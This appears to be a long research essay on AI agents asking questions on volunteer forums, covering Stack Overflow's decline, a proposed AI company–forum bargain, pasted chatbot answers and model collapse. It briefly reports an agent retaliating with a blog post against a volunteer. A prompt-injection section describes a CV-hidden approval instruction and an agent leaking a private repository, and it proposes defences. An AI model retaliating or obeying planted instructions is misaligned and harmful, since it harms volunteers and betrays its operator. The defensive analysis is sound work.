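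Even if the operator never asked for the blog post, they gave the agent a place to publish it and left it up. As with Kai Gritun, the people dealing with the account could not tell who ran it, so Shambaugh could not ask anyone to take the post down. One case is weak evidence of how often agents retaliate, but a volunteer who has read about it may hesitate to close an agent's question, or may close it without giving a reason.

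### Why people answer strangers

Stenberg could ignore the reports sent to curl, but he writes that he and his colleagues carry on because they love the work, feel responsible for software that runs everywhere, and take pride in it. Most people who answer forum questions have less at stake, so whether they answer depends more on what they get from the exchange.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code. Of the 128 who gave usable answers about differences in effort, 57 per cent said they explain more to someone who has visibly worked hard. When they saw little human work behind a submission, 45 per cent said they switched to checking whether the code was safe and did no teaching. One reviewer called it "unfair and unsustainable" to save an author ten minutes by taking up an hour of a reviewer's time.

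Volunteers who enjoy teaching mind most when there is no learner behind a question. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who used to like reviewing beginners' mistakes, because they came from a real effort to learn, but who now felt it was "free work for robots". Another said that a newcomer's code once showed where they were confused, but that a language model hides this confusion. Volunteers who can't see what the asker has misunderstood have less to correct and less reason to try.

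An agent may store an answer for later use, but it won't become a colleague who takes over some of the volunteers' work. Wachs and colleagues' upvote experiment suggests that some people who get help go on to help others, so a forum where agents replace human askers loses some of its future answerers. Beginners also lose a chance to learn each time an agent completes a "good first issue".

Agents differ less from people here than it may seem, because most people who ask questions don't come back either. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but supplied under 2 per cent of the changes. Volunteers have long helped strangers anyway, partly because some of them later helped in return and partly because the answers stayed online for others.

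Some volunteers' motives, such as enjoying a hard puzzle or earning a reputation, don't depend on who is asking. These motives suit a site that collects solutions. A beginners' forum or a support group depends much more on volunteers wanting to help the person who asked, and money would be an awkward substitute for that.

An operator can restore part of the exchange. When judging whether a newcomer's AI-written code was credible, 82 per cent of Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave high weight to a professional response to feedback, and only 23 per cent to an active GitHub profile. More than half wanted suspected drive-by contributors to show, before review began, that they understood the code. For a question, the equivalent would be an operator who reads the replies, runs the suggested test and reports what happened.

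This survey relies on reviewers' own accounts of what they do, and many of them review code at work rather than as volunteers. Its questions about AI-written changes always came after those about human-written changes, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, the answers fit what the mentors wrote unprompted on their own mailing list.

### When the time is well spent

Some of the work that agents create for volunteers is worth doing. Stenberg has used AI tools to find more than 100 bugs in curl that other methods had missed. Aisle, a security company, used an agent to find three flaws in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Stenberg (2026) also describes a batch of 45 AI findings in curl. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one came with a recommended change that would have created the reported weakness.

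Preparation makes a large difference to whether maintainers confirm a report. Liu and colleagues submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered, after people had rerun each test on the latest version of the software and checked that the test used it as intended. Maintainers had confirmed 70 per cent of these reports and rejected two by the time the paper appeared. Across the whole dataset, which includes many reports without a verdict, they had confirmed about 26 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of preparation, because all 53 reports came from automated testing that produces a crash anyone can repeat.

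Checking an agent's work before submitting it takes the operator's time instead of the volunteers'. In *CHIA (2026)*, agents tried to fix 16 randomly chosen issues in CIRCT, a set of tools for designing chips. The system set aside nine as unclear or not bugs and two as already fixed, and it repaired the other five. A graduate student new to CIRCT then spent about an hour per issue checking the changes before sending them to the maintainers. The team also avoided every issue marked for beginners, as the project's AI policy required.

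A well-prepared question from an agent can take less of volunteers' time than a careless one from a person. Suppose a person forgets to mention which version of a library they use. Forty readers spend a minute each, and two volunteers each spend 10 minutes on a fix for the wrong version and then 15 on a fix for the right one, for a total of 90 minutes. If an agent instead gives the version and a short program that shows the fault, the readers need half a minute each and the two volunteers eight minutes each, for a total of 36 minutes.

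The advantage disappears if the operator posts three such questions for each one the person would have asked, since three take volunteers 108 minutes. Better questions reduce the time volunteers spend on each post, but only a limit on the number of posts can control the total.

How strict that limit should be depends on the forum. Stack Overflow now gets a small fraction of the questions it once did, and some smaller forums get even fewer. If volunteers could answer 20 questions a day and only five arrive, the queue formula gives an average wait of 1.6 hours. Four more questions a day from agents would raise the wait to about 2.2 hours, which few people would notice. Each question would still take a volunteer's time, but on a quiet forum that volunteer may have wanted more questions to answer.

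## Could agents' questions help forums survive?

Agents might help a forum that has run short of questions by asking some. The strongest argument for letting them is that each question creates a page that later readers can search, correct and reuse, whereas only the person who asked can read a chatbot's reply. If agents get stuck on problems that people used to raise in public, their questions could replace some of the pages that people no longer write.

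### Questions that moved into private chats

An archive like Stack Overflow's is a knowledge commons, a stock of questions and answers that a community builds and anyone may freely read and use. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes what readers lose when the questions go elsewhere. Someone who found a public thread two years later could read the comments, which might warn that the fix had stopped working in version 3. In a private chat, the solution stays in one person's history, and five members of a team can ask the same question and get five slightly different answers.

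Atwood, Stack Overflow's co-founder, is happy for chatbots to answer common questions. In *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, a talk he published on his blog Coding Horror in July 2026, he points out that the site was always meant to spare most programmers from having to ask. Chatbots can also recognise a duplicate question when it is worded entirely differently, which he had thought basically impossible. But he wonders where the next training data will come from if everyone consults chatbots in private.

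Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. Cornelißen's figures from the site's public database show that new questions nearly stopped over the same years.

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
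| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall is probably even steeper than 99 per cent, according to PPC Land (2026). The figures for single months are unreliable. PPC Land's earlier query found only 3,314 questions for December 2025, and a later query found more, which deletions can't explain. Both sources still show a collapse of similar scale. The counts also don't measure reading, and the archive of roughly 24 million questions may still have many readers.

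Nearly half of the fall from the peak came before ChatGPT existed. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that moderators went on strike in 2023 and the site changed its rules on AI content, so the later fall isn't all due to chatbots either. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49 per cent were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation. Questions from agents wouldn't help people who left because of that treatment.

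### How much of the decline ChatGPT caused

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) was an early attempt to isolate ChatGPT's effect. It compared Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less opportunity or reason to switch to a chatbot. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese; OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were for university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT then handled badly. The data covered the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release and the 25 weeks after it.

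Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites from the change on Stack Overflow. Anything that affected all five sites equally, such as a holiday, cancels out. On this measure, Stack Overflow lost 15 per cent of its posts on average over the 25 weeks, and about 25 per cent by the end. For questions alone, the average loss was 10 per cent, and the estimate was less certain. Votes on posts barely changed, which suggests that people did not take only their bad questions to ChatGPT. Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most, probably because models had seen the most text about them.

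Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25 per cent as a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites too. But their method also attributes to ChatGPT the effects of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) make this objection in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. They then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and still found differences as large as the published estimates, because the two groups had already been diverging.

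At the real launch date, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. That result covers only the first six months, and it is little guide to Stack Overflow, where a 99 per cent fall in questions since November 2022 is more than ordinary drift. It does limit the argument for agents' questions, which fits technical question-and-answer sites but is much weaker for a legal advice forum where people were still asking one another as often as before.

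### The harder questions that remain

Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, interpret the decline more hopefully. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises their work as showing that the questions people still post are longer, harder and more informative than before. If so, the site is mainly losing questions that chatbots can already answer.

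A larger study supports them. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7 per cent three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 per cent. The easy questions disappeared mostly from popular topics, where models had plenty of text to learn from. Stack Overflow gave a similar account when it replied to reports of its death, saying that 64 per cent of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions and that developers report asking more advanced ones (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

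These percentages are shares of a shrinking total, so the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share grows. If Han and colleagues' percentages held across the whole site, people posted about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 (15 per cent of 109,120) and about 2,200 in December 2025 (53.8 per cent of 4,166). On that rough estimate, the number of advanced questions fell by more than four-fifths. Agents presumably encounter many of the problems that are no longer posted, while working for people who would once have asked about them.

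It is less clear whether anyone is left to answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answering more than on asking, perhaps because a smaller audience brings less recognition. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites earlier work that found instead that newcomers left and veterans stayed. More recently, *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reported on research that found experts leaving. Agents can give experts something to work on, but experts who answer for recognition need human readers, and agents can't supply those.

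### A bargain between an AI company and a forum

The agents discussed so far post individually, each for one operator. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) instead proposes that an AI company collect questions its model handles badly and offer some of them to a forum. The forum chooses which to publish. The company gets answers from human experts to learn from, the forum gets challenging questions and more activity, and neither pays the other.

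The exchange runs in weekly rounds:

1. The company has a pool of candidate questions, for instance from conversations that left users dissatisfied.
2. It sends the forum at most 100 of them. It keeps the rest to itself, because the full list would show competitors where the model is weak.
3. The forum applies its own selection rule, which it need not disclose, and publishes at most 50.

This design deals with two problems that agents create when they post on their own. The forum has agreed to receive the questions and can reject a whole batch that seems to serve only the company, and the number of questions is limited. A company could also merge duplicates before sending them, so that a thousand agents stuck on one fault would produce one question, though Fono and colleagues don't mention this.

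The two sides want different things from a question. The company learns most from one that its model finds confusing, even if hardly anybody else cares about it. The forum wants questions that its members will read and discuss. Fono and colleagues give every question q two values, g(q) for the company and f(q) for the forum. If S is the set of published questions, each side's total benefit is the sum over that set:

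G(S) = Σ g(q) and F(S) = Σ f(q)

To judge how well the bargain works, they need to know what the two sides could achieve if they shared everything. They define the ideal set, S*, as the 50 questions with the highest Nash product, G(S) × F(S). This measure comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining and favours sets that give both sides something. Suppose one set is worth 10 to the company and 2 to the forum, and another is worth 6 to each. Both add up to 12, but the second ranks higher because its product is 36, compared with 20 for the first.

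Each side's recovery rate is its benefit under the real arrangement divided by its benefit from the ideal set, S*. If S is the set the forum actually published, the company's rate is G(S) / G(S*) and the forum's is F(S) / F(S*). A side with a rate of 60 per cent loses 40 per cent of the benefit of full cooperation because of secrecy and separate decisions.

Fono and colleagues prove that finding the ideal set exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They therefore used three shortcuts, such as letting the two sides take turns picking their favourite question. They compared each side's result with the best result that any of the shortcuts gave that side. A single set of questions usually could not give both sides these best results, so the reported recovery rates are probably too low.

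### What the simulation found

Fono and colleagues tested the bargain on nearly 400,000 real questions, most of them from July 2024 to July 2025. They came from Stack Overflow and four related sites, on mathematics, English, the Ubuntu operating system and the typesetting system LaTeX. In each simulated week, the company's pool was a random half of the questions posted that week. Three small open models served in turn as the company's model: Pythia 6.9B and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

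For the company's benefit they used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-five chance would have a perplexity of 5. Fono and colleagues calculated it over the first 64 tokens of each question. For the forum's benefit they used the number of times people had viewed the question, adjusted so that weeks and sites were comparable.

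The two measures were almost unrelated. Their average rank correlation was −0.064, on a scale where 1 means that the most confusing questions were also the most viewed and −1 the reverse. So a company that sends the questions that confuse its model can't assume they are the ones the forum's readers want.

The simulated forum trained a classifier to predict which questions would attract many views, and published only those that scored highly. The company tried choosing its 100 questions at random, by highest perplexity, and by perplexity multiplied by the estimated chance that the forum would accept the question. It learned to estimate that chance from the forum's past decisions. Under the third method, a question with a perplexity of 60 and a 20 per cent chance of acceptance scores 12, so it ranks below one with a perplexity of 30 and a 70 per cent chance, which scores 21.

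| How the company chose | Company's recovery rate | Forum's recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 58–70% |

A company that chose questions only to benefit its own model left the forum worse off than random choice did. When the company also considered which questions the forum was likely to accept, both sides gained. Its own benefit rose by between a quarter and a third across the three models, because the forum accepted more of its questions. A company could do this out of self-interest, by noticing which questions the forum turned down.

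Some questions scored highly for both sides. The examples from Fono and colleagues involve new AI software, including an error that appeared when a programmer ran Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. Models handle a new tool poorly when their training data doesn't cover it, and many people meet the same error in the same month. If agents' questions can help a forum, it is probably with errors like these, which agents that use new tools all day are well placed to find early.

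### How far to trust the result

The simulation used only questions that people had written and already posted, so the views counted as the forum's gain had happened without any bargain. It shows that two parties with separate aims can choose well from existing questions, but not that questions from an AI company would bring a forum anything extra, or that readers would treat a labelled question like one from a person.

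Views are also a poor measure of what a struggling forum needs, since a page can attract thousands of readers from search engines and still have no good answer. Counting views may even favor the wrong questions. A researcher named Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton that routine questions generate traffic, and chatbots now answer those. The model also leaves out any burden on the forum. The limit of 50 represents moderators' limited capacity, but the hours that volunteers spend on answers never reduce F, so each extra question appears to be a gain or at worst harmless. In the terms of the posting rule, Fono and colleagues count something like B and leave out E.

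Perplexity measures how surprising a question's wording is to a model, which isn't the same as whether the model can answer it. One of the least surprising questions in the study's examples asks for the largest rectangle of a given shape that fits inside a rotated one, a real puzzle in clear English. One of the most surprising has the title "3DS OutScale programmatic user", which may be surprising mainly because it is hardly a sentence. Fono and colleagues assume that such noisy questions are rare. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the best current models could probably answer many of the questions with high perplexity. No model learned from an answer during the study, so it is unknown whether the answers would have improved one.

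The arrangement might also be hard to run. A classifier that Fono and colleagues trained once and never updated became worse than guessing within a year because readers' interests changed. A real forum would therefore have to keep updating its rule. The company would also have to remove private details from questions that came from users' chatbot conversations, and those users never agreed to publication.

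The number of questions agents post matters more now than when Fono and colleagues collected their data. In September 2026 people posted about 226 questions a week on Stack Overflow. One company's agents, posting 50 a week, would add 22 per cent. Five companies with the same deal would add 250 a week, so most of the site's new questions would come from machines. Fono and colleagues modelled one company and one forum, and they acknowledge that several companies might behave differently. A forum could protect itself by limiting the total number of questions from all companies.

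Quora, a general question-and-answer site, has shown its users machine-generated questions, so its records could supply some of the missing evidence. The useful figures would be how often those questions received careful answers, compared with people's questions on the same subjects, and whether the people who answered them came back. Without them, Quora's example shows only that a site can publish machine-generated questions. Quora's questions also differ from a stuck agent's, because a question written to start a discussion may have nobody waiting for the answer.

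### What a field trial would need

A trial would begin with the forum's agreement and a label on every question. To make a fair comparison, the forum could divide its topics at random into two groups and publish the company's questions in only one of them, for perhaps twelve weeks. Researchers would record how many of people's own questions were answered in each group, how long those people waited, how much time volunteers spent on the company's questions, and how many volunteers were still active a few months later.

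Stack Overflow now gets few questions, but still enough for a trial to detect a large effect. At September's rate, people would post about 2,700 questions in twelve weeks, or 1,350 in each group. If about 60 per cent normally receive an answer (an invented figure), a trial of that size would probably detect a drop of five or six percentage points. In practice it would be less sensitive, because questions on the same topic tend to have similar chances of being answered. The trial could miss a smaller drop, which is a reason to start with well below 50 questions a week.

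For the company, the test is whether the answers improve a model. It could train two copies of one model, one with the forum's answers and the other with the same amount of other material, and then give both problems that arose after the trial. It should also find out what a current model can do with more searching and computing time, because an answer the model could have reached alone for a dollar doesn't justify taking half an hour of a volunteer's time.

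The trial should have a stopping rule that everyone accepts in advance. If people's questions take noticeably longer to get answered, the forum stops publishing the company's. A forum can't easily get its regulars back once they leave, and it would be the one to bear the loss if the experiment went wrong.

### Whether AI companies should pay

Fono and colleagues' model doesn't let an AI company pay a forum for the volunteers' answers it benefits from, for two reasons. Volunteers may stop answering if they see the forum collecting money for their unpaid work, and a forum that depends on an AI company's money may gradually start to serve that company. They claim only that unpaid deals deserve study, not that every deal should be unpaid.

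Both worries are reasonable, but they apply to unpaid deals too. If a company trains a commercial model on free answers, it still makes money from volunteers' work, and the forum gets no share. A forum could also come to depend on a company's questions as easily as on its money. Once a company supplies half of a site's activity, it can pressure the site by threatening to leave, even if it has never paid a fee.

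Under a data licence, an AI company pays the site's owner. OpenAI made such agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024. Some Stack Overflow users rebelled against theirs and the site banned them, which is the loss of trust that Fono and colleagues fear. PPC Land reports that Reddit's data licensing brought in $36 million in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Stack Overflow has less bargaining power because its volunteers' posts carry an open licence, and PPC Land doubts that the few new questions it gets are worth much as data. A licence also pays for pages that already exist, so it gives nobody a reason to write new ones unless the owner spends the money on the community.

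An AI company could pay experts directly instead of relying on volunteers. Fono and colleagues call hand-made training data prohibitively expensive, which may be true for millions of examples, but they propose asking only 50 questions a week. If an expert charged $200 for a careful answer, a year of answers would cost $520,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. A better objection is that the company may not find anyone selling the knowledge, especially when it concerns an obscure tool that a few hobbyists understand. Privately bought answers also don't add to public knowledge unless the company shares them, but it could publish them under an open licence and let the forum's members correct them.

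Payment for each answer is the riskiest form of payment on a volunteer forum, because it puts a price on what people were giving away and rewards fast answers over careful ones. A company could instead pay a fixed yearly contribution towards servers and moderation. It would owe the same amount even if the forum published none of its questions, so the payment wouldn't reward the forum for accepting more. The members would still need to know the amount and have a say in how the forum spends it, since they do the work that the company is paying for.

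## What happens to the answers

When somebody replies to an agent's question, the agent has to decide whether to believe the reply and act on it. The thread usually stays online, where later readers may rely on it and AI companies may collect it as training data. A wrong answer can spoil the agent's task and later mislead other people and models.

### A chatbot's guess under a person's name

An agent asks the public because people may have information that its model lacks. But some people answer forum questions by pasting them into a chatbot and posting what comes back. The agent then receives another model's guess under a human name, and may give it more weight than its own.

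Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, ran a detector on about 230,000 answers posted on Stack Exchange sites in the four months after ChatGPT's release. It flagged 3.6 per cent as AI-generated. On sites that banned AI answers, the rate fell sharply after the ban, though not to zero. On non-technical sites, a ban also cut the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours by 6.7 percentage points, perhaps because some of the AI answers had satisfied the people who asked.

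Another detector found far less on Stack Overflow. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT answer each forum question and measured how closely the posted answer resembled ChatGPT's. It flagged only 146 of 50,000 answers from November 2022 to April 2024, or 0.3 per cent. Moderators had probably deleted others already, since the site bans generated text. To check the detector, the researchers proposed edits that replaced 50 of the flagged answers with a notice that they were AI-generated, and reviewers accepted 47. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each proposed edit already labelled the answer as AI-generated. The check also didn't measure how many AI answers the detector missed, and the detector works poorly on short answers and those that are mostly code.

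*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites, excluding Stack Overflow. From spring 2023 these words were about 14 per cent more common than their earlier trend predicted. The words rose about 29 per cent relative to ordinary words of similar frequency on the third of sites where people had edited their answers least, and did not rise on the third where people had edited them most.

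Word counts can't identify individual AI answers, and people may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary by reading its output. Still, the sites with the largest rises were mostly small forums about particular products and technologies, where an agent might well ask about an obscure fault. Other estimates vary just as widely. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work that put AI text at about 2.5 per cent of Reddit posts and roughly 40 per cent of news contributions on Medium and Quora.

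Most of this text dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer AI text is harder to detect. Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign that AI-written replies had built up faster in Reddit's advice communities than in its hobby communities by 2024–25. But the better of their two detectors had an AUROC of 0.939 on replies by GPT-4o and only 0.698 on replies by GLM-5.2, a 2026 model. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

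Crowds of readers make a different mistake, which is to take real media for AI-made. Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, vote on whether pieces of media are real or AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that their odds of mistaking a real item for AI grew by about 16 per cent a month. If the same happens with text, readers may dismiss a volunteer's honest answer as a chatbot's.

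The evidence on accuracy is older still. Liu cites a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues that found errors in about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions. In *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) found that ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 had particular trouble with questions about frameworks and libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 hard questions that nobody on Stack Exchange had solved, and the answers from the best model of August 2025 passed their screening on only 15 per cent of them. Today's models are much better, so these figures are a poor guide to the AI answers that people post now.

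### Why a second model may fail too

Even a very accurate model may be of little use to a stuck agent, because the agent posts only problems its own model failed to solve, and models often fail on the same problems.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 (5.2 per cent), more than twice the share Chen predicted from how often pairs of models fail together. On programming problems, which Chen graded by running the code, every model failed on the same 7.9 per cent.

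Models also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that in one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

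This makes agreement between replies less reassuring. Suppose two people paste in answers from different chatbots to a question with four possible answers, and each chatbot is right half the time, independently of the other. Both are right in 25 per cent of cases and both are wrong in another 25 per cent. If they chose their wrong answers at random, they would give the same wrong answer in about 8 per cent of cases, so an answer they agreed on would be right 75 per cent of the time. With the 60 per cent overlap, they give the same wrong answer in 15 per cent of cases, so an answer they agree on is right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

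Asking more chatbots may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the other models often outvoted those that were right.

An agent can get some protection against pasted chatbot answers by saving its model's own best guesses before it posts. A reply that repeats one of those guesses adds little unless it includes something the agent lacked, such as a log from a real device. If a reply contains only advice, the agent can ask which version the person used and what happened when they tried the fix. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer may make up those details too, so the agent should test the suggested fix where possible and see whether the fault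 disappears.

### Replies that try to take control

An agent that runs a stranger's suggestion risks prompt injection, in which someone plants text where the agent will read it to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV that tells an AI recruiter to approve the application. On a forum, the planted text could be part of a reply that looks helpful.

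In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is hard to prevent. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into an ordinary web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by telling the database which part of a request is a command and which part is data. A language model has no such division. It receives the operator's instructions and the forum reply as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection.

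A public post can be enough to make an AI agent leak private data. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, the security company Noma Labs opened an issue in a public project and got GitHub's own AI agent to publish the contents of a private project.

Replies to an agent's own question are especially risky because a good answer is usually a set of instructions. If a volunteer tells Codex to change a setting and restart the simulator, Codex should probably do it. Asking would be pointless if the agent had to ignore every instruction in a reply. An attacker can also read the question and learn what software the agent uses and what kind of fix it is waiting for. If the question is clearly labelled as coming from an AI, the attacker also knows that an agent will read the replies. This is a drawback of disclosure, but unlabelled agents are also at risk, since attackers can plant text on any popular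 page and wait for an agent to read it.

David C recommends limiting what a hijacked agent could do, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model that reads something from another party should keep only the access that party would have. A stranger on a forum can't open Balić's private files or post from his GitHub account, so an agent that has just read a stranger's reply shouldn't be able to either.

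An operator could apply this rule in three steps. First, a process with no tools reads the thread and writes down the proposed fix. A second process then tries the fix in a disposable virtual machine with no stored passwords or internet connection. Finally, the operator reviews the change before it is applied to the real project. The second process needs its own limits because the first may copy planted text into the proposed fix. If the agent has already reduced the fault to a small test program, it can try the fix on that without exposing private code.

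Other defences help less. Marking the reply as untrusted text makes an attack harder but not impossible. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases is weak because an attacker can keep rewording them. Logging everything the agent reads and does may reveal an attack early, since attackers often need several attempts, but somebody has to check the logs.

People can also fall for a malicious command. But an agent working unattended can carry out many commands before anyone notices, so an overnight run needs these limits more than a supervised session does.

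### From a forum page to the next model

A mistaken reply can do harm even when nobody intended any. The contamination loop is the cycle in which people or agents post AI-written text, companies collect it as training data, and later models learn from it. For the stalled firmware, it could run like this:

1. An agent asks why the bootloader stops.
2. Someone pastes in a chatbot's reply, which recommends a setting that doesn't exist.
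3. Few readers know the chip, so nobody objects, and the reply collects a vote or two.
4. An AI company copies the page into its training data.
5. The next model learns about the setting and recommends it to other people, some of whom post it again.

The loop can break at any of these steps. The agent could try the setting and report that it failed, a reader could correct the answer, or the company could leave the page out. A single page may also have little effect on a model trained on billions of others, unless it is one of very few pages about that chip.

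The agent's question also adds AI text to the archive, even if people write every reply. Its logs record what the simulator did, but its theories about the cause of the fault are guesses that later models may learn as facts. The page is more useful to both readers and models if the agent separates its guesses from the logs and reports which theory turned out to be right.

Errors can also spread without retraining. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the technical loop from a social one, in which people choose which machine-written text to keep and repeat. For example, a blogger who copies the imaginary setting into a tutorial spreads the mistake before any company trains a model on it.

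Liu suggests that AI text is probably more common on sites where people seldom edit their answers. If so, an average for all of Stack Exchange would be of little help to a company deciding which pages to distrust. But Liu measured vocabulary rather than accuracy, so the least edited sites may not be the least accurate.

### The loop in its simplest form

Besides individual errors, researchers worry about model collapse, in which a model that learns from earlier models' output may gradually lose the variety of the original human text. The basic mechanism appears even in a model with only two parameters.

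Suppose some real-world quantity follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ², a measure of spread. The loop starts with n real samples. A computer fits a normal distribution to them, draws n new samples from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, and repeats. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the general form of this loop.

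The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average. Its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve that produced the samples. After t rounds,

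expected variance = ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ × σ²

With n = 100, each round keeps 99 per cent of the expected variance, so about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 rounds.

The average understates the usual loss, because a few runs keep much of their variance by chance and pull the average up. A typical run keeps only about 13 per cent. Replacing n with n − 1 in the estimate would remove the bias, but a typical run would still lose variance by chance and keep only about 36 per cent. The mean also moves, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance) from its starting point.

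Rare values decline the most. In the original distribution, about one value in 22 lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original level and the mean stays the same, only about one in 1,000 lies that far from the mean. On a forum, the rare values would be unusual faults and fixes, which a stuck agent is most likely to need.

Larger samples slow the loss. With n = 10,000, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still about 99 per cent of the original. Language models train on far more text than that, but an obscure chip may appear on only a few dozen pages, so the loss of information about it may be closer to that of a small sample.

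### What happens if the old data stay

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each generation of a model only on the previous generation's output, for five to ten generations, and the rarer parts of the original distribution disappeared. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) contrasts that set-up with ordinary training, which mixes machine-written and human text.

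Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They found that models can avoid collapse if new synthetic data are added to the original data instead of replacing them. To see why, suppose each round adds n = 100 new samples to all the earlier ones, and the computer fits the next normal curve to the whole collection. Round i then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(n × i²), which approaches 1 so quickly that the total loss of variance stays small.

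| Rounds | Variance left if new samples replace old ones | Variance left if they accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98% |

By round 100, the original samples make up only 1 per cent of the collection. The result holds because each new batch is a smaller share of the collection than the last and can shift it less.

Old pages in public archives also mostly stay online when new ones appear, which is a good reason to doubt predictions that models will soon forget most of what they know. But old pages can't cover newer subjects, and for a chip that came out after chatbots became common, there may be no large stock of human answers to keep. Adding pages also doesn't correct false statements in existing ones, so the imaginary bootloader setting would remain in the archive.

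### Mixing and filtering

More recently, *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* tested mixtures with up to 50 per cent synthetic (machine-written) data over one to three rounds of training. Models kept their performance when 10 to 20 per cent of the data was synthetic. Three rounds is a short test, however, because models will be trained on data from the web for many more.

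However, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can trigger collapse. Results differ partly because "collapse" can mean different things. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that researchers have linked repeated training on synthetic data to a loss of rare cases, larger prediction errors and smaller gains from extra data. A model could keep its scores for a few rounds and still have one of these problems. The paper also reports that the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

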